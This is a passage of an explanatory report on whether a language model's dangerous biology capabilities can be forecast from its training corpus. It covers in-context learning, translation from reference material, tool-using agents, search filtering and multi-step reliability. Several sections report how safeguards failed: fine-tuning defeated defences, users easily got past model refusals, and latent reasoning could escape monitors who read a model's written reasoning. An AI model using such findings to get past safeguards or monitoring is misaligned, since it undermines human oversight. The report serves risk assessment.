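The researchers tested three families of models on 16 datasets, using both versions and one with normal labels. With random labels, even the smallest GPT-3 model, with 350 million parameters, beat guessing by about 10 percentage points after eight examples. Larger models and more examples hardly increased this margin. With meaningless labels, small models did badly, but scores rose steeply with model size and the number of examples. Given 16 examples, the largest GPT-3 model did as well with meaningless labels as with normal ones.

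A forecaster who tested only a small model might therefore conclude that examples do little more than identify the task, and be wrong about a larger model trained on the same text. But the large models only learned new names for a distinction they had already learned from countless positive and negative reviews in their training data. Pan and colleagues concede that what they call learning could be an advanced kind of recognition. They also found that scores with meaningless labels rose more slowly on a harder task, judging whether one sentence follows from another.

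Niu, Dutta and colleagues (2025), in *Illusion or Algorithm?*, gave models strings of randomly chosen tokens, which had no familiar meaning. They repeated the beginning of a string later in the prompt and checked whether the model continued it as before. The models could do this, although they are very unlikely to have seen the same strings in training. They did worse when the strings contained rarer tokens, whereas a simple copying rule would work equally well with any token. The researchers conclude that in-context learning goes beyond memorising the corpus but still depends on its statistics. On complex tasks, the ability grew gradually and predictably during pretraining, so a developer may be able to track it before training ends.

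### A language from a grammar book

Translation is a harmless way to study what a model can learn from a large amount of new material. In 2023 Garrett Tanzer and colleagues built a test called Machine Translation from One Book, in which a model translates between English and Kalamang using reference material in its prompt. Kalamang is a language of Indonesian Papua with fewer than 200 speakers and almost no presence on the web. According to *Cartridges* (2025), the reference material consists of a grammar book, a bilingual word list and 375 pairs of translated sentences.

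Tanzer also learned to translate Kalamang from the same material. NLP News' *True Zero-shot MT* reports that he read the grammar for more than ten hours and did the translations over several weeks. The first models tested all did worse than he did. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, which could take in the whole book at once, later came close to his level.

This seemed to show that a model could learn a language by reading an explanation of its grammar. Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language* by splitting the book into its example sentences and its explanations. They gave each part to a smaller model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, and scored the translations with chrF++, a 0-to-100 measure of how many short runs of letters and words a translation shares with a correct one.

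| Material in the prompt | Tokens | English to Kalamang | Kalamang to English |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 11.0 | 12.7 |
| Whole book | 99,600 | 34.4 | 34.4 |
| Examples and word pairs from the book | 18,300 | 30.8 | 34.7 |
| Explanations only | 81,300 | 22.6 | 27.5 |
| Example sentences with glosses | 22,700 | 33.7 | 32.8 |
| Separate word list only | 9,000 | 29.1 | 27.9 |

Nearly all of the benefit came from the examples. The explanations filled more than four fifths of the book but helped less than a word list a ninth as long. A prompt with five example sentences, about 800 tokens, scored 38.9 for translation into Kalamang, higher than a prompt with the whole book.

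Some grammatical information did help. Glosses are notes that give the meaning and grammatical role of each part of a word. Adding them to the example sentences raised the score for translating into Kalamang from 26.6 to 33.7, but did not help with translating from Kalamang. Gemini may have been able to use grammatical information when it was attached to an example, but not when it had to find the relevant rule in a long discussion written for linguists.

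Petty, Goe and Linzen (2026), in *Evaluating In-Context Translation with Synchronous Context-Free Grammar Transduction*, reached a more favourable conclusion about grammars. They invented pairs of languages with new words and exact rules, so no model could have seen them in training. They gave the model the rules and a sentence to translate, and counted only exact matches as correct. On the smallest grammars and the shortest sentences, GPT-5 was almost always right. Models can therefore translate from a description alone, at least when it is short and precise and includes the vocabulary.

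Accuracy fell sharply as the grammars grew from 25 rules towards 10,000. Models often chose the wrong word from the vocabulary, made up a word or left one untranslated. Accuracy also fell for longer sentences, partly because of how the translations were scored. A model that gets each word right 97 percent of the time, independently, would get 74 percent of 10-word sentences right but only 22 percent of 50-word ones.

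The corpus also affected how well GPT-5 used the new rules. It translated best into languages written in the Latin alphabet, less well into those written in Cyrillic, and worse still into Hebrew. It failed almost completely when the Hebrew included vowel marks. The rules were equally explicit in every case, but these scripts are progressively less common in written text. A forecaster could therefore expect a model to make more mistakes with an unfamiliar notation, even when the prompt explains it fully.

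### Training a model to use its prompt

Post-training can improve a model's use of new material without teaching it anything about the subject. In *Reinforcement Learning Elicits Contextual Learning of Unseen Language Translation*, Šnajdr, Vamvas and colleagues (2026) trained small models on four varieties of Romansh, a Swiss language, and seven other languages with little written text. Each prompt included dictionary entries, example sentences and, where available, passages from a grammar. The model wrote several translations of each sentence, a program scored them against a correct translation, and training made those that scored above average more likely.

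The researchers then tested the models on five languages they had left out of this training, including Kalamang. With reference material in the prompt, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model had an average chrF score of 18 out of 100 before the training and 27 after it. Unlike chrF++, chrF counts only letters. Without the material, the trained model averaged 12, so it had mainly become better at using a dictionary and examples, whatever the language. Ordinary fine-tuning on correct translations worked better for the languages in the training data but lowered the average on the five new ones to 9.

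One Kalamang sentence means "Rustam wanted to bathe but he felt cold." The model trained with reinforcement learning translated it as "Rustam sees and hears the sound" without reference material, and as "Rustam wants to wash and he feels cold" with it. The dictionary and examples again mattered most. When the researchers trained and tested the model without the dictionary, its score for translating into Kalamang fell from 34.6 to 26.3. The score fell to 27.3 without the example sentences, and only to 33.2 without the grammar.

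These scores can be misleading because a translation can share most of its letters with the right answer and still be wrong. For example, the model with ordinary fine-tuning turned "Granny Ruslan's grandmother is still strong" into "Granny Ruslan is still strong", which is about a different person. Petty and colleagues found that such measures greatly overestimate how often a translation is correct. The five languages are also not equally new to models. Aycock and colleagues treat one of them, Guarani, as a language that models have already seen in training.

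Still, the experiment suggests that a forecast based on the corpus could miss a dangerous capability. A developer could filter virology out of the training data and then train its model to make better use of reference material on law or car repair. If the skill carries over between subjects as it did between languages, this training would also make the model better at using a virology paper, and searching the training data for virology would not reveal the improvement.

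### Inside and outside the training mix

The best experimental evidence that the bound still applies to in-context learning comes from models that process numbers instead of text, which lets researchers know exactly which tasks a model has seen. In *Pretraining Data Mixtures Enable Narrow Model Selection Capabilities in Transformer Models*, Yadlowsky, Doshi and Tripuraneni (2023) trained small models on prompts that each contained several inputs with their outputs. The models had to work out the relationship from these examples and predict the output for another input.

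A model trained on a mixture of straight lines and waves could identify which type a prompt contained and predict well in either case. Its predictions became erratic when the prompt contained a line and a wave added together in similar proportions, a combination it had not been trained on. Models trained on waves also failed at frequencies far outside the usual training range. Yadlowsky and colleagues conclude that impressive in-context learning may depend more on how much the training data covers than on any general ability to learn.

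*Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (Raventós, Paul and colleagues, 2023) found that a model could solve new tasks if it had trained on enough different ones. Each task was a fixed rule for turning eight numbers into one, by multiplying each number by a hidden coefficient and adding the results with some noise. The researchers compared the model with two ideal methods. One assumes that the rule in the prompt is one of the training rules, while the other, called ridge regression, allows for any rule.

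The difference is easiest to see with a single coefficient w and noise of variance σ². The first method estimates w by averaging the training values, and gives each value a weight proportional to

exp(−Σ(y − wx)² / 2σ²)

which is larger the better that value fits the examples. Ridge regression ignores the training values and calculates

w = Σxy / (Σx² + σ²)

Suppose training included only the values 1 and 3, σ² is 0.25, and the prompt pairs an input of 1 with an output of 5 and an input of 2 with an output of 10, so the true value is 5. The first method estimates almost exactly 3, the closest training value, while ridge regression estimates 25 / 5.25, or about 4.8.

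With up to about 64 training tasks, the model behaved like the first method, which uses only the training rules, and did badly on new tasks. With many more tasks, it came to match ridge regression, even on rules that were not in its training data. The effect of adding training examples per task reversed somewhere between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks. More examples pushed the model towards the first method below that threshold and towards ridge regression above it. This reversal is a problem for the quantity reading of the bound, because the effect of more data depended on how varied the tasks were.

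These models had still seen tasks scattered across the whole range of possible rules. In *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025) left an entire region out of the training data. They treated each rule as a direction in ten-dimensional space and trained models only on directions within a certain angle of a fixed one. Once that angle reached about 120 degrees, the models did well on every direction, including nearly opposite ones. At smaller angles, they did well mainly on directions like those in their training data.

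In ten dimensions, an angle of 120 degrees includes about 94 percent of possible directions, so the models needed very broad coverage before they could handle the rest equally well. They showed some ability outside the training region from about 45 degrees, which covers less than 1 percent of directions, so weaker generalisation required much less data.

These results can be reconciled with those of Yadlowsky and colleagues. Raventós and colleagues trained a model on linear rules and tested it on new linear rules. Yadlowsky and colleagues tested theirs on the sum of a line and a wave, which belonged to neither of the families in the training mix. Both results fit the procedures reading of the bound, on which a model can apply a procedure it has learned to new inputs but cannot use one that was absent from its training.

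For a language model, however, nobody knows where one task family ends and another begins. Yadlowsky and colleagues, whose models had only 9.5 million parameters, note that task families, training mixtures and combinations are all less clear in natural language. Translating Kalamang with a dictionary may count as a new member of a large family, because a typical corpus contains many languages and dictionaries. Answering a question from a virology abstract may likewise belong to a family that covers questions about all scientific abstracts. If so, a filter that removes every virology paper removes some members of the family but leaves the procedure for answering such questions intact.

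### What a forecaster should measure

A forecaster can't read this ability off the corpus, so someone has to test for it. For each hazardous subject, the forecaster needs a closed-book score, an open-book score on the same questions, and the difference between them:

gap = open-book score − closed-book score

Here is how three imaginary models might do on a test with four options per question:

| Model | Closed-book | Open-book | Gap |
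|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 90% | 10 points |
| B | 27% | 85% | 58 points |
| C | 27% | 30% | 3 points |

Testers need both closed-book and open-book scores to tell the three models apart. B and C look equally safe on the closed-book test, but B answers almost as many questions as A once the user supplies the right paper, so its low closed-book score is reassuring only if users cannot get the paper. The gap between the two scores is small for both A and C, because A already knows most of the answers and C either cannot use the material or has a safeguard that stops it. Before relying on C's low score, testers should fine-tune the model and repeat the open-book test, since that combination defeated every defence that O'Brien and colleagues tried.

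The open-book score also depends on what the testers put in the prompt. A single abstract that contains the answer is close to the easiest case. The translation results suggest testing worked examples separately from explanations, and adding material until accuracy falls. Testers who want to be sure that a correct answer came from the prompt should use facts that are too new to be in the training data, or invent facts as Petty and colleagues did. To estimate uplift, they would also have to give the same documents to people without a model.

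## Search, software tools and agents

In the open-book tests, researchers put the right document into the prompt, but many AI systems can now fetch documents themselves. Researchers call a system an agent when a developer has connected a model to tools, such as a search engine or a program that runs code, and the model's output determines which tool runs and when. A forecast from the corpus covers only what the model stores in its weights, so it can fail when a tool supplies something the corpus lacked.

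### How an agent works

A language model only produces text, so it needs a second program, called a scaffold, to open web pages and operate other tools. The scaffold lists the available tools in the prompt, along with the format for requesting each one.

Suppose somebody asks what share of the letters in a human gene are G or C, a routine question in molecular biology. The agent works in a loop:

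1. **Plan.** The model writes that it needs the gene's sequence and then a count of the letters.
2. **Call a tool.** It writes a request to a gene database. The scaffold runs the search and pastes the result into the prompt.
3. **Read the result.** The model's next output notes that this is the mouse version of the gene.
4. **Revise.** The model writes a corrected request, receives the right sequence, and writes a short program to count the letters.

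The loop ends when the model gives an answer or reaches a limit. In one set of tests for Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report*, the limit was five tool calls per question.

The model's weights do not change during the loop. An agent depends on the same ability to use supplied text that open-book tests measure, but the model's own requests determine which text it receives. Repeated attempts can make up for poor requests. If each search has a 40 percent chance of finding a document, three independent searches have a 78 percent chance (1 − 0.6³) of finding it at least once. Real searches are less independent, because if a document isn't online, every search will miss it.

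### What each kind of tool adds

Search adds facts. Suppose a task needs one fact, and let p be the probability that the model knows it from training. Let r be the probability that the model finds it by searching, and u the probability that it then uses the fact correctly. The fact is unavailable only if both routes fail, so

availability = 1 − (1 − p)(1 − ru)

If p is 0.3 and ru is 0.8, availability is 1 − 0.7 × 0.2, or 0.86. A perfect filter on the corpus would reduce p to zero, but availability would fall only to 0.80. This is why Anthropic's Jerry Wei expected data filtering to become less effective as models use more tools.

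The formula assumes that the two routes succeed or fail independently. They probably don't, because a fact that is rare in the corpus is often hard to find online as well. Suppose half the facts are common, with p = 0.6 and ru = 1, and half are obscure, with p = 0 and ru = 0.6. Then p still averages 0.3 and ru still averages 0.8, but average availability is 0.80 instead of 0.86.

Filtering matters more when a project needs many facts. With the original numbers, and treating the facts as independent, a model without search would recall all ten needed facts about six times in a million. With search, all ten would be available 22 percent of the time (0.86¹⁰), or 11 percent if a filter had removed them from the corpus (0.8¹⁰). The filter would halve the chance of having all ten facts, but search would raise it by much more.

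Running code lets a model calculate reliably. Razeghi and colleagues found that GPT-J multiplied numbers that were common in its training data much better than rare ones, but a calculator handles both equally well. Code also helps a model copy text exactly. *LABBench2*, the 2026 set of biology research tasks, includes DNA sequences of 3,000 letters or more. A model that copies each letter correctly 99.9 percent of the time would copy 3,000 letters without a mistake only about 5 percent of the time, while a program would do so every time. The model must still have learned to write the program, but it can learn that from ordinary software, which no filter for hazardous biology would remove.

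Specialised scientific models can give a language model abilities learned from other data. The genome model Evo 2, for example, learned from about nine trillion letters of DNA. A language model that can run Evo 2 gains access to what Evo 2 learned, even if the language model's own corpus contained no genomes. In a July 2026 brief, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says that AI systems could lower barriers without advancing biology, by reducing the expertise people need to use existing tools.

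A forecaster would therefore have to examine the training data of every model that an agent might run. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* cites a survey that counted 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools across 76 countries. Of the tools the survey assessed in detail and classed as potentially dangerous, 61.5 percent were fully open source. Other people can also change an open tool after its release. Researchers fine-tuned Evo 2 on data from 110 harmful human viruses that its developers had excluded from training, and it gained a modest ability to identify variants that escape immunity.

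Trials can give a system information that no corpus contained, because nobody had run the experiment before. Coscientist, a system built on GPT-4, designed chemical reactions, ran them on automated laboratory equipment and used the results to improve the reactions. A few trials can narrow the options quickly. If each result halved the remaining possibilities, ten trials would identify one out of 1,024.

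Real experiments are noisier, usually rule out fewer possibilities, and cost money for equipment and materials. But they are a particular problem for proposals to control data. Bloomfield and colleagues, for example, want to restrict existing laboratory measurements of dangerous viruses, but an agent connected to a suitable laboratory could help produce new measurements.

### The same models with and without tools

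The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* compares four open-weight models with and without a search tool on LitQA2. This set has 199 biology questions, each of which usually requires one particular research paper. The tool searched a library containing every paper the questions were about. The models had to write a suitable query, pick out the right paper and work out the answer.

The tool raised scores greatly. LitQA2 was also the only LAB-Bench task in the report on which at least one model matched or beat human experts. However, the conditions were close to ideal for search, because the library was small and always contained the right paper.

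*LABBench2* gives a more realistic picture. Its makers tested leading models, including Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, first alone and then with tools, mainly web search and code execution. The benefit depended heavily on the task:

| Task | Questions | Result with tools |
|---|---|---|
| Finding facts in research papers | 168 | Large gain |
| Finding facts in patents and clinical trials | 241 | Large gain |
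| Finding facts in papers' supplementary files | 125 | Some gain, but well below the main text |
| Reading a figure in a paper the model must find | 101 | Extracting the information remains difficult |
| Looking up records in scientific databases | 86 | Still among the hardest tasks |
| Working with DNA and protein sequences | 400 | Large gain |
| Planning how to assemble DNA | 14 | Large gain |

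r and u vary a lot between kinds of source. Models read figures well when testers supplied the image, less well when they received the whole paper, and worse still when they had to find the paper. They also did very badly when they had to retrieve a sequence themselves, even with the latest tools. The agent in the earlier example would be more likely to fail at fetching the gene than at counting its letters.

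The *LABBench2* paper calls tools a "great equalizer" on sequence tasks, because they brought the scores of different models closer together. The availability formula predicts the same effect for facts. If two models use search equally well but have different values of p, the gap in availability between them is

(p₁ − p₂)(1 − ru)

Suppose one model knows 70 percent of the relevant facts and another knows 10 percent. If search supplies 80 percent of the facts each model lacks (ru = 0.8), they reach 94 and 82 percent, and the gap shrinks from 60 points to 12. A forecaster who compared their training corpora would correctly predict which model knew more, but would greatly overestimate the gap once both could search.

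### Agents that run biological software

*Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (Lee, Worland and colleagues, 2026), a study for the research organisation RAND, tested whether agents can use specialised scientific software. It covered seven leading models, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and the open-weight DeepSeek v4 Pro.

The researchers began with 61 questions about which program to use for a job. Of these, 32 described only a function, such as designing a protein, and 29 described a biological goal that carried some risk. In the multiple-choice version, agents chose from 53 programs. A random guess would be right about 2 percent of the time on questions with one correct answer, and more often on those with several. Six of the seven models scored above 80 percent on the questions about functions. All seven did slightly worse when they had to name a program without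 a list.

Scores were lower on the questions about risky goals, partly because some models refused to answer or a content filter stopped them. But accuracy also fell among models that answered nearly everything. Lee and colleagues caution that they wrote the two sets of questions separately, so the ones about risky goals may have been harder. Every agent could search the web, so the scores don't separate what the models learned in training from what they found by searching.

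The agents then had to operate EVEscape, which estimates how much a mutation would help a virus escape the immune system, and ESM3, the protein model that testers had earlier prompted to reconstruct hazardous proteins. The tasks were deliberately simple. With EVEscape, agents had to reproduce calculations from a published paper after the researchers had removed the tables of results. With ESM3, one task was to redesign a harmless fluorescent protein so that its sequence was less than 90 percent identical to the original. The researchers did not check whether the new proteins would work.

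Agents that attempted the EVEscape task could generally complete it, but few did so in all ten attempts. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 produced no results for one of the task's two viral proteins because they refused or a filter blocked them every time. Results with ESM3 were also mixed. Agents had done much worse on an earlier task using AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures. Lee and colleagues cite OpenAI's results, in which a fine-tuned version of GPT-4o succeeded 10 percent of the time and other models, including o1, never did. The tasks differ, so comparing the results gives only a rough idea of progress.

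SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, found a similar pattern in its own test of agents and biological models. Its *2025 in Review* reports that agents could use protein design software effectively but not consistently.

Inconsistency offers limited reassurance, because a user can run an agent again. If an agent succeeds 60 percent of the time, at least one of three independent attempts will succeed 94 percent of the time. This helps only a user who can recognise the correct result. A novice may have no way to tell that an escape score, for example, is wrong.

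The most useful result for a forecaster is that many of the agents' failures came from mishandling data or from a single misstep during a long task. Lee and colleagues also gave some agents extra biological information, to imitate users with more expertise. This helped with the fluorescent protein but not reliably with the other tasks, and many models did worse with it when redesigning a protein from influenza. If these results are typical, removing biology from a model's corpus may do little to stop it from running biological software, because the skills it lacks are general ones. Web search also made little difference, since the programs' own files contained nearly everything the agents needed.

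### A search of DNA databases

In September 2026, Anthropic announced a discovery that may be an example of agents finding something that no document stated. The company said that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found an enzyme system resembling CRISPR, a bacterial defence against viruses that biologists adapted for editing genes. If all of the agents ran the whole time, they did nearly 20,000 hours of work, or about ten years for one person working full-time. The system's function was still unknown in early October.

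Other scientists dispute how much of the discovery was Claude's. Hunt (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* that Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, called the discovery "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. Mestre did not allege deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. According to The New York Times, Anthropic said that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team could not read them.

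These explanations have different implications for a corpus forecast. If the agents worked largely alone, general skills and a database were enough to find a pattern that Claude had not read about. If people told the agents where to look, human expertise supplied part of the ability, and a user without it might not get the same result. If the Copenhagen work had reached the model, the discovery would be much weaker evidence that agents can go beyond their training data.

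Anthropic could help settle this by publishing the instructions and the agents' full logs. A better test would be for another group to give agents the same databases and a neutral instruction, such as to look for unusual gene systems, and see whether they find this one. Even if people did guide the search, the raw evidence was in the DNA databases, so a search of Claude's text corpus probably would not have predicted the discovery.

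### If people can search for themselves

O'Brien and colleagues raise an objection to concerns about models that can search. If a search tool can find dangerous information for a model, a person could use the same tool directly. The model might then answer correctly but give that person little uplift.

*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* describes a RAND exercise in which people planned biological attacks with or without a language model. The two groups' plans showed no statistically significant difference in viability. In Zhang and colleagues' study of novices working at computers, people with models also did no better on a virology design problem than people without them when everyone had the relevant paper.

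The objection works well for facts that anyone can look up and understand. For harder material, it depends on the person being as good as the model at finding and using the information. Suppose a novice and a model have the same search engine and each find the right document 90 percent of the time, but the novice then uses it correctly 20 percent of the time and the model 80 percent. The novice alone would succeed 18 percent of the time and the model 72 percent.

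A person first has to choose the right source or program. Someone who has never heard of a protein design program is unlikely to search for one by name. The agents in the RAND study usually named a suitable program from a description of the job, but the study had no human comparison group, so we don't know how well novices would have done with a search engine and enough time.

The best evidence about interpreting what a search finds comes from the main results of Zhang and colleagues. Both groups could search the internet, but people who also had models scored more than five times as high on the Virology Capabilities Test as people with the internet alone. The novices without models either could not find the answers online or could not work them out from what they found. This suggests that a person with a search engine cannot easily replace the model, at least for written questions.

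Evidence about applying information is more mixed. Hong and colleagues found no significant benefit to novices from using models in a real laboratory, but the models only gave advice, and the control group could also search. According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, junior researchers edited genes with the help of CRISPR-GPT, an agent system that plans experiments and designs the molecules that guide the editing. In three other experiments, OpenAI's o4-mini-high wrote instructions for a laboratory robot, which assembled DNA correctly. A robot can replace some of the manual skill that the novices lacked, but someone has to own the robot and set it up.

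The size of the benefit probably also depends on the user. The same review suggests that people with some university training in biology may gain more than complete novices, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. O'Brien and colleagues may therefore be right about a beginner looking up a single fact but wrong about a biology graduate trying to use unfamiliar software.

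### Filtering what the tools return

A developer that runs its own agents can screen search results in the same way that it screens a corpus. If a filter blocks a share f of the facts that the agent would otherwise have found and used, then

availability = 1 − (1 − p)(1 − (1 − f)ru)

If p is zero and ru is 0.8, blocking 90 percent of these facts lowers availability from 0.80 to 0.08. If the facts are still in the weights and p is 0.3, availability falls only to about 0.36. The two filters therefore work much better together than alone.

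Blocking 90 percent of facts is much harder than blocking 90 percent of documents. If ten web pages state a fact and a filter independently misses each one 10 percent of the time, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65 percent. The agent also has to find that page, but it can keep searching. Text filters are of little use when a tool returns a table of numbers or a protein sequence. Programs that check DNA orders have often relied on similarity to known hazardous sequences, so they may miss a design with a different sequence but the same function.

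Developers also train models to refuse dangerous tasks, which could stop an agent before it calls a tool. In the RAND study, refusals and content filters blocked many requests to closed models and far fewer to open-weight ones. Lee and colleagues call this defence "brittle" because it depends on users revealing what they want the information for. In Zhang and colleagues' study, 89.6 percent of participants reported little difficulty in getting information that could be used for harm, despite the models' safeguards.

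A developer can instead limit who gets the tools or the abilities. Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) reports that Claude designed proteins that attach to 14 chosen targets, an important step in developing drugs. Anthropic does not make protein design generally available in its most capable model. RAND researcher Steph Guerra wants similar limits on the datasets most open to misuse, so that only legitimate scientists use them.

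None of these measures restricts someone who downloads an open-weight model, because that person chooses the tools and can leave out the filters. A company that hosts its own model has more control. If it connects an agent only to a fixed library, a forecaster can base the forecast on a search of both the library and the training corpus. If the agent can also run specialised models, the forecaster needs to know what those models were trained on. If the agent can run experiments, some of the relevant information will not exist until after the forecast.

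## Combining learned pieces into new abilities

A list of 100 skills contains 3,921,225 different sets of four. Showing each set once in each of 100 subjects would take about 392 million passages. A list of 10,000 skills contains about 416 trillion sets of four, more than ten times the number of tokens in a 30-trillion-token corpus. No corpus can show them all, so a model that handles a large share of them must have combined skills in ways that its corpus never showed.

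Compositional generalization is a model's ability to combine things it learned separately into a new ability. It makes forecasting harder because a corpus can contain every piece of an ability without an example of the whole. For example, a corpus might have pages about fish tanks, pumps and plant nutrients but nothing about aquaponics, the practice of growing vegetables in water from fish tanks. A search for aquaponics would find nothing, but a model trained on this corpus might still be able to design a working system.

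### A theory and a test

The count alone doesn't show that models have this ability. Arora and Goyal (2023), in *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, argue that they gain it as they grow. The theory assumes that each passage of text draws on a few skills picked at random from a long list, and that a reader needs all of them to understand it. It also relies on a published formula for the loss of a model with N parameters trained on D tokens:

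loss = 1.61 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

The 1.61 measures the unpredictability of language, which no model can remove. The rest of the loss comes from the model's errors, and it falls by about half if N and D both grow tenfold.

Suppose a model misunderstands 10 percent of the passages that need four skills, and a tenfold increase in scale halves this to 5 percent. Two such passages joined need up to eight skills, and the larger model will understand both about 90 percent of the time (0.95²), which is as well as the smaller model did with four skills. Arora and Goyal point out that a model competent at even 10 percent of the possible skill combinations must have learned some that its corpus did not contain.

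The assumption that text combines skills at random is the weakest part of the theory. Writers combine some skills constantly and others almost never, and a hazardous combination may be unlike anything in ordinary text. The theory is also about understanding a passage, which is easier than carrying out a plan.

Yu, Kaur and colleagues (2023) built the *Skill-Mix* test on the same idea. They listed 101 language skills, such as metaphor and red herring, and 100 fairly rare topics, such as sewing and duelling. Each question combines a random topic with several random skills, and the model must write a few sentences on the topic that use all the skills. For one question, GPT-4 had to write three sentences about duelling that showed self-serving bias, a metaphor, a statistical syllogism and everyday physics. It wrote as a duellist whose victory was as certain as an object's fall to the ground,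 and who could lose only because of uneven terrain. The researchers themselves needed more than seven minutes on average to answer a question with four skills.

Most models of the time could not combine three skills well, but GPT-4 did reasonably well with five. There are about 7.9 billion ways to choose five of the skills and a topic. Yu and colleagues estimated that at least a third of GPT-4's correct answers used a combination that had not appeared in its training corpus. They based this estimate on how rare the skills and topics are, because OpenAI has not published the corpus.

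Leaving out the 17 most common skills made Skill-Mix much harder for most models. So how often each skill appeared in the training data still mattered, as the quantity reading predicts, even though the combination did not have to appear there. Skill-Mix is also a fairly loose test of combination, because a paragraph can contain a metaphor and a syllogism that don't depend on each other. In a laboratory procedure or a computer program, each step has to use the result of the one before.

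### Joining two facts

The simplest case of one step depending on another is a two-hop question, which requires two facts. For example, a model can work out which element's atomic number equals Nikola Tesla's age at death if it knows that Tesla died at 86 and that element 86 is radon.

Researchers have to rule out shortcuts before they count a correct answer as evidence that a model combined two facts. Yang, Kassner and colleagues, in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, give the example of asking which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model might answer "the United States" because the actor and the country often appear together in its training data. They therefore left out questions where the two names might have appeared together in training.

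*Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) avoided the problem by fine-tuning four models, including GPT-4o, on invented facts until they could recall every one. The models could then answer new two-hop questions well if they wrote out their reasoning, but they did no better than chance when they had to answer immediately. One explanation, which *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) draws from earlier studies of models' internal activity, is that a model often finds the linking fact but its later layers do not use it.

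Newer models do better with real facts they have already learned. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, Gemini 3 Pro correctly answered 60 percent of two-hop questions and 34 percent of three-hop questions without writing out any reasoning, while Claude Opus 4 correctly answered 31 and 7 percent. These results are consistent with the experiment on invented facts, because a real fact usually appears in the training data many times and in many contexts.

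Small models don't show this progress, so this is another case where a small pilot model would mislead a forecaster. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) trained models with up to 8 billion parameters on a trillion tokens and tested them on a puzzle of seven short sentences. Three sentences gave people's birth years, three named someone else born in the same year as each of them, and the last asked for someone's birth year. No model reliably beat the 33.3 percent expected from guessing.

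Leading models usually write out their reasoning, so a failure to combine facts silently offers little protection. This limitation does help people who monitor models by reading that reasoning, because they will have less to find if a model can combine hazardous facts without writing anything down.

### A fact that no document states

A model may also learn a fact that appears nowhere in its training data if enough documents contain indirect evidence of it. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein and colleagues (2024) tested this with five well-known cities. They gave each city a meaningless name, such as "City 50337" for Paris, and fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on about 5,000 statements per city, which gave its distance and direction from known places. One statement put City 50337 about 16,900 kilometres from Sydney.

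The distance from Sydney shows only that the city lies somewhere on a circle around Sydney. A distance from a second place narrows this to the two points where the circles cross, and a third distance usually determines which point is correct. The researchers used only places at least 2,000 kilometres away, so a short distance could not reveal the city's rough location. They also added small errors to the distances to stop the model from matching figures it had memorized.

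The fine-tuned models named the city correctly 56 percent of the time on average, without written reasoning or examples in the prompt. They also assigned a 57 percent probability to the right local food when the wrong options came from neighbouring countries. To do this, they had to combine the distances with what they had already learned about geography and cooking.

In other tasks, models learned a coin's bias from the results of single flips, and could define a mathematical function after seeing only its inputs and outputs. Combining two of the learned functions was much harder, and the models beat the comparison score by only 6 percentage points. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks where the researchers tried both. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) reviews related work in which models could describe a behaviour they had learned only from examples.

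An open-book test would have missed the result with the cities. GPT-3.5 essentially failed when the researchers put up to 200 of the statements in its prompt. But they did not let it write out its reasoning, and a current model that could do so might succeed.

This is a problem for data filtering, because a filter can delete every statement of a hazardous fact and leave the indirect evidence for it. But the experiment made the inference easy by giving the models thousands of similar statements and nothing else to learn. Real evidence would be sparser and more varied, and Treutlein and colleagues thought the models of 2024 were unlikely to make such inferences in a dangerous subject. Some facts, such as certain laboratory measurements of viruses, may leave no indirect evidence.

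A more realistic test would use pretraining. Researchers could remove every direct statement of a harmless fact from a corpus, leave the indirect evidence, and compare a model trained on what remains with one trained on the full corpus. They could then remove the indirect evidence too, train another model, and check whether the ability to state the fact disappears.

### The arithmetic of long tasks

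In *Faith and Fate*, Dziri and colleagues (2023) studied tasks with many steps that depend on one another, including multiplication and Einstein's puzzle, which involves working out who lives in which house from a list of clues. GPT-4 multiplied pairs of three-digit numbers correctly 59 percent of the time, according to Dziri's summary of the work. Dziri and colleagues argue that the models matched parts of a problem to sequences of steps they had seen before, without necessarily learning a general method. They also argue mathematically that performance can fall rapidly as problems need more steps.

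The basic reason is simple. If a model gets each step right with probability p, and the steps are independent, then

chance of completing n steps = pⁿ

A model that is 95 percent reliable at each step completes a 20-step task 36 percent of the time, while one that is 99 percent reliable completes it 82 percent of the time.

| Reliability per step | 5 steps | 20 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
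| 90% | 59% | 12% | 0.003% |
| 95% | 77% | 36% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 95% | 82% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 98% | 90% |

GPT-4 could score 59 percent on multiplication even if it had learned the individual steps well. If we count the digit products, carries and additions as 20 steps, a model that gets each step right 97.4 percent of the time would score 59 percent.

A developer can make a model more reliable at a hazardous task without adding any hazardous data, so searching the corpus for hazardous documents would not reveal the improvement. More practice with software and mathematics might make the model better at following instructions and keeping track of earlier results. If this raised its reliability at each step of a 20-step hazardous task from 95 to 99 percent, its chance of completing the task would more than double.

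The same arithmetic may explain some of the abilities that seem to appear suddenly as models grow. Suppose three successive models are 80, 90 and 99 percent reliable per step. They would complete a 20-step task 1, 12 and 82 percent of the time. A forecaster who measured per-step reliability could have anticipated the third model's jump, which would be a surprise to anyone who measured only completed tasks.

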